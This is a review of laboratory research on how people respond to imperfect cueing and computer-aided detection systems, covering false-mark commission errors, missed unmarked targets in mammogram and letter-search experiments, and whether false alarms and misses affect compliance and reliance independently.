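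These figures probably understate how many cancers volunteers failed to see, because the experiment scored whole images and so counted an accepted empty box as a hit. A rough correction is to assume that volunteers who failed to see a cancer accepted the misplaced box 47% of the time, as they did in empty mammograms. The 24.4% of cancers scored as misses would then be 53% of the unseen cancers, so volunteers would have failed to see 46% of all the cancers in these images. The same correction raises the figure for Experiment 5 only from 17.7% to 20%.

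Hidden errors of this kind could also explain another result. When volunteers in Experiment 4 reported a mass in an image with a cancer, they called it cancerous 74% of the time if there was no box and 60% of the time if the box was in the wrong place. In Experiment 5, the figures were 81% and 72%. Kunar and colleagues suggest that volunteers came to assume that a mass outside the box was harmless. But some volunteers may have missed the cancer and classified the tissue inside the box instead, which would also have led to more wrong answers.

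### Why a known target protects the observer

In Experiment 2 of the same study, volunteers looked for one particular cancer that they had seen beforehand. They reported it in 2.8% of empty mammograms with a false box, at both high and low prevalence. Without a box, they reported it in 0.8% at high prevalence and 2.0% at low prevalence. Neither prevalence nor the box had a statistically reliable effect. These volunteers also worked through 5,000 low-prevalence mammograms, so a long experiment alone doesn't produce the error rates of Experiment 4, and uncertainty about the target seems to be needed too.

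The false box did attract attention in Experiment 2. Volunteers took longer to correctly decide that a mammogram showed no cancer when it had a box, by about 0.16 seconds at high prevalence and 0.08 seconds at low prevalence.

Kunar and colleagues explain the effect of ambiguity through visual working memory, the small store in which people hold the images they are currently using. A searcher who has to remember eight masses has a weaker image of each, so a harmless patch is more likely to seem to match one of them. Even without prompts, the range of masses raised false reports from under 1%, when volunteers searched for a single cancer, to between 11% and 13% in Experiment 3. Kunar and colleagues add that switching between remembered images takes time, so searchers may be drawn to trust the box instead, but their experiments did not test this second idea directly.

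Experiment 2 can't show that volunteers gave the box less weight, because they almost never made false reports, and at such a low rate even a substantial change in their criterion adds only a few. It does show that a false box causes little harm when the observer can easily tell that the marked tissue isn't the target. Radiologists can seldom tell so easily, because both tumours and healthy tissue vary.

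### An arrow, a map and a picture

Warden and colleagues tested a different kind of ambiguity, in which observers knew exactly what the target looked like but had to distinguish it from a lookalike. They placed 48 objects made of toy blocks around a room, and 56 students wearing headsets searched for them. Before each search, the student studied a picture of the target for five seconds. In different blocks of trials, the headset showed either no cue or one of the three cues from their earlier experiment: the arrow, the small map or the picture of the target (the icon).

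The cues were always correct for half of the students. For the other 28, they were wrong on 17% of trials, or two out of 12 for each type of cue. On those trials, the target was missing and the room instead contained a similar object that differed from it in two ways, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present". Warden and colleagues had warned these students that the cues might be wrong.

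When the cue was wrong, students made errors on 87% of trials with the arrow, almost the same share with the map, and 57% with the icon. When the cue was correct, they made errors on 11% of trials with the arrow and 20% with the icon. Without any cue, they made errors on 35%. The paper is inconsistent about the wrong-cue rates. It also gives rates of about 92% and 60%, and one sentence describes the 57% as correct responses. The rates of 87% and 57% follow from its main accuracy figures and fit whole numbers of errors in the 56 wrong-cue trials for each cue type.

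Warden and colleagues conclude that the most effective cue was also the one that students followed most blindly. They link this to the "lumberjack" principle in automation research, which holds that the more an automated system helps when it is right, the more harm it does when it is wrong. An earlier study of soldiers with helmet displays found a similar pattern. Comparing the arrow with the icon supports the principle, since the arrow made searches about ten seconds faster than having no cue, while the icon made them slower. Comparing the arrow with the map supports it less well, because students were reliably faster with the arrow but followed both cues equally often when the cues were wrong.

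Unlike the arrow and the map, the icon never pointed at the wrong object. On the "wrong" trials, it still showed the true target, which was absent, so students could compare that picture with the lookalike. With the arrow or the map, they had to compare the lookalike with a picture they had last seen before the search began. They may have made more errors with these cues because they couldn't check properly, rather than because they trusted the arrow too much to try. Keeping a picture of the target visible alongside the arrow would separate the two explanations. If errors fell to the icon's level, the difficulty of checking would be the main cause.

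"Blindly" is too strong in any case, because students took longer to respond when the arrow was wrong, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem or at least hesitated. The 87% also does not measure the effect of the arrow alone, since some students would have chosen the lookalike without a cue. Warden and colleagues do not report separately how often this happened. They estimate it from the error rate across all uncued trials, but searching a room that contains a lookalike and no target is probably harder.

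Following the arrow was also a reasonable policy. The arrow was right on 83% of trials, while students working alone were right on 65%. Across all trials, students using the imperfect arrow were right about 76% of the time. They would have done better by always selecting what it pointed at, because they lost more by rejecting correct arrows than they gained by catching wrong ones.

### When people dismiss false cues

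People often discount false cues, which is the main objection to treating commission errors as a general danger of cueing. Volunteers reported nothing on 89% of the falsely marked mammograms in Experiment 5 and on 97% in Experiment 2. According to research that Warden and colleagues cite, people notice a system's false alarms more readily than its misses and trust it less as a result. After enough false alarms, people may begin to ignore the cues altogether, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

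People may also choose not to look at the cues. In the experiment with 1,000 mammograms per condition, volunteers in one condition first judged each image without prompts and could then ask to see them, which they did on only 34% of trials. Their overall rate of false reports was 17%, compared with 30% when the prompts appeared automatically. But when they asked and the software had marked healthy tissue, they made more false reports than volunteers who saw the same kind of prompt automatically, although the evidence for this difference is modest. One plausible reason is that they asked when they were unsure and the false prompt then persuaded them, but the experiment did not measure how unsure they were.

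An observer who dismisses most false cues can still make many commission errors if false cues are common. At 1% prevalence, the example detector from earlier places 99 false marks in 1,000 images. Someone who reported a target on 11% of them, as in Experiment 5, would make about 11 false reports in a set with 10 real targets, though not all of those reports would be due to the cues.

False cues are most likely to mislead when the target could take many forms, when the marked object closely resembles a target, or when the observer has to check the object from memory instead of against a picture. Observers dismiss false cues more easily when they take the time to check. Haste and fatigue probably increase the risk of being misled, though Experiments 4 and 5 compared different people and did not vary either directly.

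Radiologists differ from these volunteers in ways that could make them more or less likely to follow a false cue. Kunar and colleagues acknowledge that long training may make radiologists less susceptible to bad prompts. A radiologist's mistake would also have far worse consequences for the patient than a volunteer's mistake had for anyone in the laboratory. But false marks may be harder for radiologists to dismiss, because the software places them on tissue that looks like cancer, whereas the volunteers' boxes were placed at random.

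## Missing a target that the cue left unmarked

An observer can check a false mark on healthy tissue, but can find a target the system leaves unmarked only by searching as if there were no system. That search can go wrong in several ways when a cueing system is running.

### What could cause the miss

The observer may skip the target, never looking at its location, perhaps because checking the marked places took up too much time.

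The observer may also stop searching too soon, which psychologists call early quitting. People who expect the software to find most targets have less reason to keep looking, whether or not it has marked the image.

An observer who looks straight at the target may still reject it because it has no mark. Alberdi and colleagues describe this raised threshold.

A false mark elsewhere in the image may also lead the searcher to accept the marked item and stop before finding the real target. Moher and colleagues point to a related effect in images with several targets, where people who have found one become more likely to miss another.

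Each mechanism should leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | Does the observer look at the target? | Time taken to answer "no target" | Role of false marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping | No | May not change | Make it worse |
| Early quitting | No | Shorter | Not needed |
| Raised threshold | Yes | May not change | Not needed |
| Satisfaction | No | Observer answers "target" instead | Essential |

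Several mechanisms can operate at once. For example, an observer who takes the absence of a mark as evidence that there is no target may both stop searching earlier and raise their threshold for reporting one. Satisfaction of search is the hardest mechanism to detect in experiments that score whole images.

### Letters hidden in noise

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked people's eyes while measuring the harm done when a target is left unmarked. Their 47 observers, who had no medical training, searched for a target letter among similar letters in visual noise. For some observers, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, while the others searched without marks.

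In Experiment 1, the observers' main difficulty was finding the target. The system improved their overall performance, but they missed unmarked targets more often than observers without the system missed equivalent targets.

An invented example shows how an overall gain can hide this cost. Suppose people find 80% of targets when searching alone. With a system that marks 75% of targets, they find 96% of the marked ones and 64% of the unmarked ones. On average, they find

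0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 64% = 88%

By this average, the system improves detection by eight percentage points. Out of every 100 targets, people using it find 12 more of the 75 it marks than they would alone, but four fewer of the 25 it leaves unmarked.

Whether cueing helps overall depends on what share of targets the system marks. If people kept finding 96% of marked targets and 64% of unmarked ones, the system would have to mark half of all targets to match unaided search. People would probably adapt to a system that missed so many targets, so the share needed may be lower.

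In the real experiment, the eye tracker showed that observers with the system looked at a smaller share of the display. They did not finish sooner, which suggests that they were skipping parts of the display more than quitting early. Moher and colleagues caution that search time was not the focus of the experiment and that some displays had several marks. The time spent checking those marks could have hidden a tendency to give up early on everything else.

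In Experiment 2, the targets were easy to find but hard to identify, and the marks gave information about what an object was instead of where to look. Observers with the system again looked at less of the display, but they were not significantly worse at detecting unmarked targets. This would make sense if the extra misses in Experiment 1 came from places that observers never looked at, because people can notice an easy-to-find target even when they search less thoroughly.

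A raised threshold should have done the most harm in Experiment 2, where objects were easy to locate but hard to judge. The lack of significant harm is some evidence against a raised threshold, but not strong evidence, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The marks also had no measurable benefit in Experiment 2, so observers may have given them little weight when judging the objects.

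### A cancer without a box

The targets in that study were fairly common. Kunar and colleagues tested rare ones in their first two mammogram experiments, in which volunteers looked for a single known cancer. Experiment 1, the baseline, had no prompts. Its 24 volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms at 2% prevalence and 80 at 50% prevalence.

Another 24 volunteers took part in Experiment 2, where a red box could appear as a prompt. They searched 5,000 mammograms at 2% prevalence, in five sessions, and 200 at 50%. Of the 100 mammograms with a cancer in each part, 60 had the box around the cancer, 20 had it somewhere else, and the other 20 had no box. About 24% of the mammograms without a cancer also had a box. The volunteers knew that the box would usually mark a cancer if one was present, but that it could be missing or in the wrong place.

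The table shows the percentage of cancers that volunteers missed.

| | Unaided (Experiment 1) | Correct box | Misplaced box | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% prevalence | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 2% prevalence | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

When cancers were rare, volunteers missed a quarter of those without a box, significantly more than the unaided volunteers in Experiment 1. The increase for misplaced boxes, from 10.2% to 14.8%, is less certain. Kunar and colleagues report no separate test of it, and the published standard errors suggest that it could easily be chance.

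Prompts did not reduce misses overall. The three low-prevalence miss rates, weighted by the number of cancers in each condition, average 11.5%, slightly worse than the unaided 10.2%. The letter searchers had benefited from marks on 75% of targets, whereas these volunteers had correct boxes on only 60%. The volunteers also found about nine cancers in ten without help, which left few misses for correct boxes to prevent but many cancers that could be missed when a box was absent.

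Experiment 2 was also five times as long at low prevalence, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed. The rate of false reports on unboxed images was 2.0%, compared with 0.2% in Experiment 1. Reluctance to report unmarked objects would have lowered that rate, so some volunteers were probably careless. Carelessness may also explain most of the 5.6% of cancers that volunteers missed inside a correct box, where finding them should have been easy. But it is a poor explanation for the much larger number missed without a box, because boxed and unboxed images appeared in the same sessions.

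### Why no box did more harm than a misplaced one

In Experiment 2, a misplaced box did less harm than no box at all, even though it gave the observer wrong information and something irrelevant to look at. The most likely reason is that the absence of a box was also informative.

At 2% prevalence, 3,750 of the 5,000 mammograms had no box, and 20 of these contained a cancer. Another 1,190 had a box around healthy tissue, and 20 of these contained a cancer somewhere else. An unmarked cancer was therefore about three times as likely in a mammogram with a false box as in one with no box, so volunteers had more reason to search the rest of the image after correctly rejecting a box than when they saw no box.

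| | Chance of a cancer still to be found | Cancers missed | Average time to reject an empty image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided (Experiment 1) | 2.0% | 10.2% | 0.93 s |
| Box on healthy tissue | 1.7% | 14.8% | 0.75 s |
| No box | 0.5% | 25.8% | 0.67 s |

As the chance of a cancer fell, volunteers gave up sooner and missed more. Three conditions from two experiments can't establish a rule, but we would expect this pattern if volunteers had learned roughly how often each kind of image contained a cancer. They rejected empty images without a box after 0.67 seconds but took an average of 1.09 seconds to find an unboxed cancer, so many searches probably ended before the volunteer reached the place where a cancer might have been.

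The scoring does not explain the difference between images with no box and images with a misplaced one. Volunteers who accepted a misplaced box would have received credit for finding the cancer, but they reported cancer on only 2.8% of boxed images that had none. Correcting for such lucky answers would change the 14.8% by less than a percentage point.

Experiment 4 reversed the order. Volunteers searching for eight different masses at low prevalence missed more cancers with a misplaced box than with no box. As in Experiment 2, a target was about three times as likely to be present after volunteers rejected a box as when there was no box (3.2% against 1.1%), so the probabilities can't explain the reversal.

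The time volunteers spent on each image may explain it. In Experiment 2, they could quickly see that the box did not contain the one cancer they were looking for, and they spent slightly longer on boxed images than on unboxed ones. In Experiment 4, the contents of the box were harder to judge, but volunteers took about 1.4 seconds to reject an empty image whether or not it had a box, so any extra time they spent on the box left less for the rest of the image. A false mark may therefore be most harmful when it takes time to dismiss and the observer doesn't spend longer on the image to make up for it.

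Experiment 5, which used the same eight masses at 50% prevalence, gives some evidence that volunteers raised their threshold for reporting an unmarked mass. When there was no box, they missed more cancers and made fewer false reports than the unaided volunteers in Experiment 3. They were no quicker to reject empty images (2.3 seconds against 2.1), and their d', calculated from the pooled rates, was about 2.5, against 2.6 for the unaided volunteers. This suggests that they searched for about as long and told cancers from normal tissue about as well, but needed more evidence to report a mass. Without eye tracking, one can't tell whether they looked at the cancers they missed.

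### Two decisions in every search

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed a model that separates these possibilities. A searcher inspects items one at a time, using an item criterion to decide whether each looks enough like a target and a quitting threshold to decide whether to continue after rejecting one. According to the model, people demand more evidence from each item and stop sooner when targets are rare.

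If q is the share of targets that the observer inspects before stopping, and r is the share of inspected targets that the observer accepts, then

share of targets found = q × r

A missing mark can reduce either number. Skipping and early quitting reduce q, while a raised threshold reduces r.

In the letter example, where the detection rates are invented, suppose people recognise 96% of all the targets they inspect. If they find 80% of targets when searching alone, they must inspect about 83% of them. If they find 64% of unmarked targets when using the system, they must inspect about 67% of those. This calculation assumes that people miss more unmarked targets with the system only because they inspect fewer of them. If they also raised their threshold for unmarked letters, the share they inspected would be higher than 67%.

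Under the model, people demand more evidence when targets are rare, so they should make fewer false reports. Kunar and colleagues found no such reduction in unaided search for eight masses. The model may still correctly describe when people quit searching, but its account of the item criterion is incomplete when the target can take many forms.

### How cue accuracy changes quitting

Moher and colleagues tested whether people stop searching early because a cue is conspicuous or because they have learned that it is useful. Moher had previously found that a conspicuous item that was never the target made people stop searching sooner and miss more targets. If conspicuousness alone were enough, cues should make people stop early no matter how accurate the cues are.

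In the new experiment, 163 people searched displays of 12 letters for a T among Ls, against background noise that imitated the texture of breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a target. One group searched without cues, while the other two saw red circles. When there was a target, the circle marked it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. The rest of the time, it marked a distractor. Half of the displays without a target had a circle too. Neither cued group knew in advance how accurate the circles would be.

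| | No cues | 75% group | 25% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, circle on target | 63% | 89% | 84% |
| Targets found, circle elsewhere | 63% | 42% | 62% |
| Time to reject an empty display, circle present | 4.45 s | 3.28 s | 4.51 s |
| Time to reject an empty display, no circle | 4.38 s | 3.53 s | 4.43 s |

People without cues saw the same displays without circles, so their 63% is the baseline for both kinds of target. Misplaced circles caused extra misses only in the 75% group. The 25% group found marked targets more often and faster than people without cues, so they were using the circles too. But they kept searching when a circle was wrong.

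The 75% group gave up about 0.85 seconds sooner than people without cues even when the display had no circle. A circle on a distractor shortened their search by only another quarter of a second. Most of the early quitting therefore came from working with a fairly accurate system rather than from seeing a circle in a particular display.

The group may have learned to quit early from how quickly they found targets. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, studied searchers who receive no feedback about missed targets. The researchers tracked each observer's eyes and secretly added a target near where the observer was looking at a chosen moment, which let them control how long it took to find. The average time to find a target, but not the variability of those times, affected when people gave up on displays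 without one.

This would explain the results from Moher and colleagues well. Their figures for marked and unmarked targets, when combined, give average finding times of about 1.8 seconds for the 75% group, 3.2 for the 25% group and 3.3 for people without cues. The 75% group also gave up sooner than the other two groups, which gave up at similar times. If the explanation is right, observers could start quitting early without ever deciding to trust the system. They would learn from their quick successes that targets turn up quickly, and they would not learn about the slower ones they had missed.

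Early quitting was also partly reasonable. When a circle was on a distractor, the chance of a target elsewhere was 20% in the 75% group and 43% in the 25% group. Moher and colleagues give 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all displays with a circle, including those where the circle was on the target. When asked afterwards, the two groups estimated the chance of a target elsewhere at 23% and 37% on average, so they had a fairly good idea of how likely further searching was to turn up a target.

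The 75% group quit slightly sooner when a circle was present, which their estimates do not explain. They thought a target was somewhat less likely in displays without a circle (18%), yet they searched those for longer. A conspicuous cue may therefore encourage people to quit for reasons other than how likely they think a target is. Moher and colleagues also suggest that a circle may make people start searching sooner, although it saved the 25% group no time on displays without a target.

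By contrast, a false box lengthened the search in Kunar and colleagues' experiment, which used a single known cancer. Moher and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with an earlier letter experiment by Russell and Kunar. They suggest that people learn how likely a target is in each kind of display. Targets were far rarer in the two experiments where a false cue slowed people down, so a cue in those experiments made a target much more likely than usual. Moher and colleagues tested only two levels of accuracy and one level of prevalence, so their experiment can't show how the two factors combine.

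It also can't measure the harm done when the system marks nothing, because every display with a target had a circle somewhere. The 42% is evidence only about misplaced cues.

### Targets seen and targets never looked at

Search times don't always show why people miss targets, because misses can increase without people quitting early. In *No stone unturned* (2026), which did not use cues, people rotated virtual cubes to look for a T on the cubes' sides. They missed more targets when targets were rare but did not give up any sooner.

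Eye tracking can separate targets that nobody looked at from targets that people looked at but failed to recognise. *Errors in visual search* (2025) describes doing this by measuring how far a missed target was from the nearest point where the observer's gaze rested. A large distance indicates a search error, and a small one indicates a recognition error. The cues in this study surrounded every place a target could be, so they did not favour any one item. They reduced errors mainly by guiding people to places they would otherwise have skipped, and did little to help people recognise what they looked at there.

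This supports the view that marks work largely by directing the eyes. It doesn't show that every unmarked target is missed in the same way, because cues at every location give observers no reason to treat some items as more suspicious than others. An experiment to measure a raised threshold would need selective marks, like those used by Drew and colleagues, and a count of the missed targets that observers had looked at. Researchers can use the same method with professionals, and *Automation bias in action* reports an eye-tracking study of ten British mammogram readers.

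In other recent laboratory work, Mbithi, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Early quitting in visual search*, compare cueing methods, and Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search*, examine who relies most on AI cues. Group averages can hide differences between people. For example, a miss rate of 25% could mean that everyone searches a little less thoroughly, or that a few people have almost stopped searching unmarked images.

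### Is it complacency?

Skitka and her colleagues interpreted the omission errors in their flight simulations as complacency, or reduced vigilance. Alberdi and colleagues object that researchers do not agree on what complacency is or how to measure it, and that calling the errors complacency blames the operator. They cite Neville Moray, who argued that the design of the automation is often at fault. They also cite Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who argued that operators may know an aid is unreliable and still depend on it to free their attention for other work.

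They also describe how the absence of a mark could lead a conscientious radiologist to make errors. For example, a screening service may be able to recall only a limited number of women. If the software leads the radiologist to recall some women she would otherwise have passed, she may become stricter about the rest to stay within the limit. She could then miss a few unmarked cancers that she would have caught without the software, although she may still find more cancers overall.

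People may also search less because someone or something else is searching too. Psychologists call this social loafing in groups of people. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a computer aid could have the same effect, even on someone who doesn't trust the aid. Of their explanations, this one is closest to complacency in the ordinary sense.

Calling observers complacent requires showing that they searched less than they should have. The second experiment by Kunar and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the time saved with the cancers missed. Aided volunteers rejected empty images without a box about 0.26 seconds sooner than unaided volunteers did, which saved about 16 minutes over 3,730 images. They also missed about three more of the 20 unboxed cancers than the unaided rate would predict. If the missing boxes caused both differences, the aided volunteers saved about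 five minutes for each additional cancer they missed.

Whether a shorter search is complacent depends on the consequences of missing a target. It may be sensible for a volunteer in a long experiment where nothing depends on the answer, but it would be indefensible for a radiologist. These experiments do not reproduce the consequences of missing a real cancer.

The letter experiment is even weaker evidence of complacency, because observers with the system searched for as long as those without it. They searched less of the display in that time. Telling them to be more vigilant might make them search for longer without making them look anywhere new.

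Kunar and Watson found that a strong warning about the consequences of CAD's errors reduced over-reliance on its prompts, while a mild warning about its fallibility made no difference. Some of the volunteers' errors were therefore within their control. That doesn't show that they had been complacent, because people also learn from a warning that a missing mark is weaker evidence of a target's absence than they had assumed.

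The choice of remedy depends on why people miss unmarked targets. A designer who blames complacency might require radiologists to record a provisional decision before any marks appear. Alberdi and colleagues warn that this extra step could add to the time pressure that cuts searches short, and that it would not help if the cause were a raised threshold.

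## Whether the two costs are independent

Lowering a cueing system's threshold leaves fewer targets unmarked but produces more false marks. How this changes observers' errors depends on whether they judge the system's marks and the absence of marks separately. If they do, more false marks should make them more sceptical of marks without affecting how they search unmarked areas. Otherwise, a run of false marks could change how they search the whole image.

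### What independence would mean

In short, the independence claim is that a system's false alarms change only compliance and its misses change only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) says that Meyer's work implied this without quite stating it.

In its exact form, the claim is that compliance should depend only on PPV and reliance only on NPV. The two forms differ because each kind of system error affects both values. If the example detector from earlier marked 50% of non-targets instead of 10%, its PPV at 50% prevalence would fall from 88% to 60%. Its NPV would also fall, from 78% to 67%, because the same 125 misses would make up a larger share of the unmarked cases. A perfectly rational observer would then rely on it a little less, even though it missed no more targets than before. A fair test of independence therefore has to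 change one predictive value while holding the other constant.

Compliance and reliance can also change at the same time without either affecting the other. When the example detector's developers lower its threshold so that it marks 90% of targets, its PPV falls from 88% to 78% and its NPV rises from 78% to 88%. Compliance should then fall because of the lower PPV, and reliance should rise because of the higher NPV.

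### Crying wolf

Frequent false alarms can also cause the opposite of a commission error, the cry-wolf effect, in which a person ignores a true alert or responds to it too late. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value (PPV). In their laboratory study, people responded more slowly to warnings with a lower PPV. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, add that well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

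Some of this scepticism is justified, since people should comply less with a cue that has a low PPV. It does harm when people dismiss a correct cue without looking at evidence that would have confirmed it. But Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, cite experiments in which people who could check a doubtful alarm against other information usually did so instead of ignoring it.

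A low rate of commission errors therefore does not show that people use a system well. They may reject false cues because they check cues carefully, or because they have started ignoring all cues.

### A gauge, a joystick and a spoken alert

Dixon and colleagues tested the independence claim with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting object on target while monitoring a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to work out its value from a needle and a bar, then compare it with a safe range that changed on every trial (for example, 5,500 plus or minus 800). They had to press a key when the value left the range.

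One group worked without an aid. The other three heard a synthesised voice when the aid detected a failure. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed on half of them.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures announced, out of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts, in 40 trials without a failure | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
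| Students' d' | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report an announced failure | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any failure or alert | 98 | 131 | 243 | 182 |

Of the two imperfect aids, the false-alarm-prone one had a PPV of 56% and an NPV of 100%, and the miss-prone one had the reverse. The comparison is clean because one group had reason to doubt only the alerts, and the other only the absence of an alert.

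The false-alarm group was slow to respond even to true alerts, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But these students still reported 93% of the failures the aid announced, so they were mostly responding late to the alerts rather than ignoring them.

Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by tracking error in the seconds before any failure or alert, when a student who trusted the aid's silence could ignore the gauge. Silence always meant that nothing was wrong for both the perfect-aid group and the false-alarm group, so if the two costs were independent, the groups should have tracked equally well. The false-alarm group tracked much worse, a statistically significant difference.

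Dixon and colleagues write that the perfect aid may have improved tracking, but they report a larger tracking error with it (131) than without any aid (98), so they may have swapped the two numbers. Either way, the false-alarm group tracked worse than both groups. *Human Factors* published the study in 2007, and later researchers cite that version for the same conclusion, that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance while misses reduced only reliance.

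These students may have tracked worse because they were preparing to check an alert rather than because they distrusted the silence. They heard an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and twelve seconds after the start, so they could learn to expect one and read the new safe range in advance. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the false-alarm group took longer to decide than the other groups. That is weak evidence, because students who have to check every alert will be slower than students who can simply accept it, even if they have prepared.

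The finding that misses did not reduce compliance comes from an easy case. The miss-prone aid gave only eight alerts, all correct, and the experimenters had told the students which kind of error to expect, so the students had no reason to doubt an alert.

### Commission and omission errors in the same experiment

Students in the false-alarm group reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms (about 11 of 32), while those in the miss-prone group overlooked only 5% of the unannounced failures (between one and two of 32).

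Dixon and colleagues do not report the unaided group's errors by type, but the group's d' allows an estimate. If the group had no bias towards either answer, its d' of 3.03 implies about 6.5% false reports and 6.5% overlooked failures. By this estimate, the aid's false alarms caused many commission errors, while its misses caused no more omission errors than one would expect without an aid.

Users of the miss-prone aid made a different error, reporting a failure on 18% of the trials when the gauge was fine and the aid was correctly silent. They seem to have guarded against omission errors partly by becoming too ready to report failures.

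These results don't transfer directly to image search. The students had one gauge in a known place, so a false alarm could not draw them to the wrong location, and they could not miss a failure by leaving part of an image unsearched.

### Crossovers in search tasks

Wiczorek and colleagues tested independence in their task of finding a 3 among nine blurred digits, with systems that made both kinds of error. To test reliance, they held NPV at 90% and gave one group of students a system with a PPV of 75% and another group one with a PPV of 95%. To test compliance, they held PPV at 90% and varied NPV in the same way. A red or green cue appeared on every aided trial, and the students learned after each response whether they were right.

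Compliance was about the same at both levels of NPV, as independence predicts, but reliance differed between the two levels of PPV. Students relied on the "no target" cue when PPV was 95% but showed no reliance on it when PPV was 75%.

Calculated from each system's d' and criterion, the low-PPV system made about 15 false alarms and 4 misses in 100 trials, and the high-PPV system made about 2 false alarms and 5 misses. The students who stopped relying on the system had seen slightly fewer misses than those who kept relying on it. Under the decision rule, a "no target" cue that is right 90% of the time should have raised their criterion by at least 1.5 standard deviations, given how well they could see the digits unaided, but they hardly moved it.

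The finding that compliance stayed stable is less certain. Each comparison involved two groups of about 15 students, so a modest effect of NPV could have gone undetected.

Stephen Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid whose reliability ranged from 55% to 100%. He found that false alarms reduced compliance greatly and reliance slightly, while misses did the reverse. In a later baggage-screening experiment, Rice and Jason McCarley again found the one-way pattern, in which false alarms affected both compliance and reliance but misses affected only reliance.

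*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) provides the strongest support for independence. In the study, 88 people flew a simulated aircraft and responded to a signalling system that was right 90% or 60% of the time. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance.

In all of these experiments, false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance. Some also found that one kind of error affected the other response, and this was more often false alarms affecting reliance than misses affecting compliance.

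If false alarms also make an observer distrust the absence of a mark, they could reduce omission errors, because the observer has more reason to search unmarked areas. The time spent dismissing false marks could cancel that benefit.

### Why false alarms might weaken reliance

One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An operator who checks a false alarm discovers the error immediately, but may learn of a miss much later or never. False alarms are also annoying. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people may come to see the system as generally error-prone, without distinguishing between its two kinds of error.

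Noticeability can't be the whole explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues found the crossover even though they displayed both kinds of cue and gave feedback after every trial. Rice and McCarley presented the aid's judgements as text messages to make misses and false alarms equally conspicuous, but false alarms still did more harm. The gap narrowed in a second experiment, when they presented the false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements. How people interpret an error may therefore matter as well as how easily they notice it.

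The baggage-screening result may not be robust. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* reports an attempted replication that did not show a general asymmetry between the two kinds of error, although people found targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one.

False alarms also interrupt people's work. In the gauge experiment, the false-alarm group heard 72 alerts, compared with 40 in the perfect-aid group and eight in the miss-prone group. A sudden sound can draw attention away from another task whether or not the listener trusts it. Dixon and colleagues suggest giving each group the same number of interruptions, which would test this explanation.

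People may also be especially afraid of overlooking a target, so anything that lowers their opinion of the system makes them reluctant to rely on it when it doesn't signal one. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this with 72 students, who again looked for a 3 in a blurred grid. After a one-second glance and a cue, students could answer immediately or give up two points to see the image again for three seconds. They gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised their chance of being right by more than ten percentage points.

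Half of the students believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same in both versions. Students whose system was prone to false alarms often rechecked the image after both kinds of cue in the cancer version, but rechecked much less in the sorting version.

This suggests that false alarms undermine reliance mainly when a miss seems dangerous, but the statistics only partly support this. The framing affected how often students rechecked with the false-alarm-prone system, and its effect was larger after "no target" cues than after "target" cues. The test for an interaction among all three factors found no reliable effect.

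A simpler result is better evidence for the fear of omissions. One system had a PPV and an NPV of 80%, so its two cues were equally trustworthy, yet students rechecked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues. They did so in the sorting version too. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that looking for a 3 still felt like a detection task, whatever the instructions called it.

Researchers also cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey as evidence that reliance is fragile. Compliance fell by about a quarter when PPV dropped from 90% to 70%, while reliance fell by a similar amount when NPV dropped only from 98% to 93%. But the two error rates rose by similar factors. The share of alarms that were false tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences that were misses rose three and a half times, from 2% to 7%. People could therefore respond to both changes in the same way and still appear unusually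 sensitive to misses.

### One kind of trust or two

Meyer's distinction suggests that people may have two kinds of trust, one in the system's signals and another in the absence of a signal. They may instead make a single judgement of how good the system is, which any of its errors can lower.

*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* describes system-wide trust theory, in which operators treat several aids as one entity, so an unreliable aid lowers their trust in the ones near it. If distrust can spread from one aid to another, operators who distrust a system's signals could also trust it less when it gives no signal.

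Chancey and colleagues question whether trust affects both compliance and reliance. They argue that it matters only when a person faces a noticeable choice and recognises a risk. An alert presents such a choice because the operator has to accept or reject it, but silence usually doesn't, because the operator just carries on. In their high-risk group, trust helped to explain how false alarms changed compliance, but they didn't find that it helped to explain how misses changed reliance.

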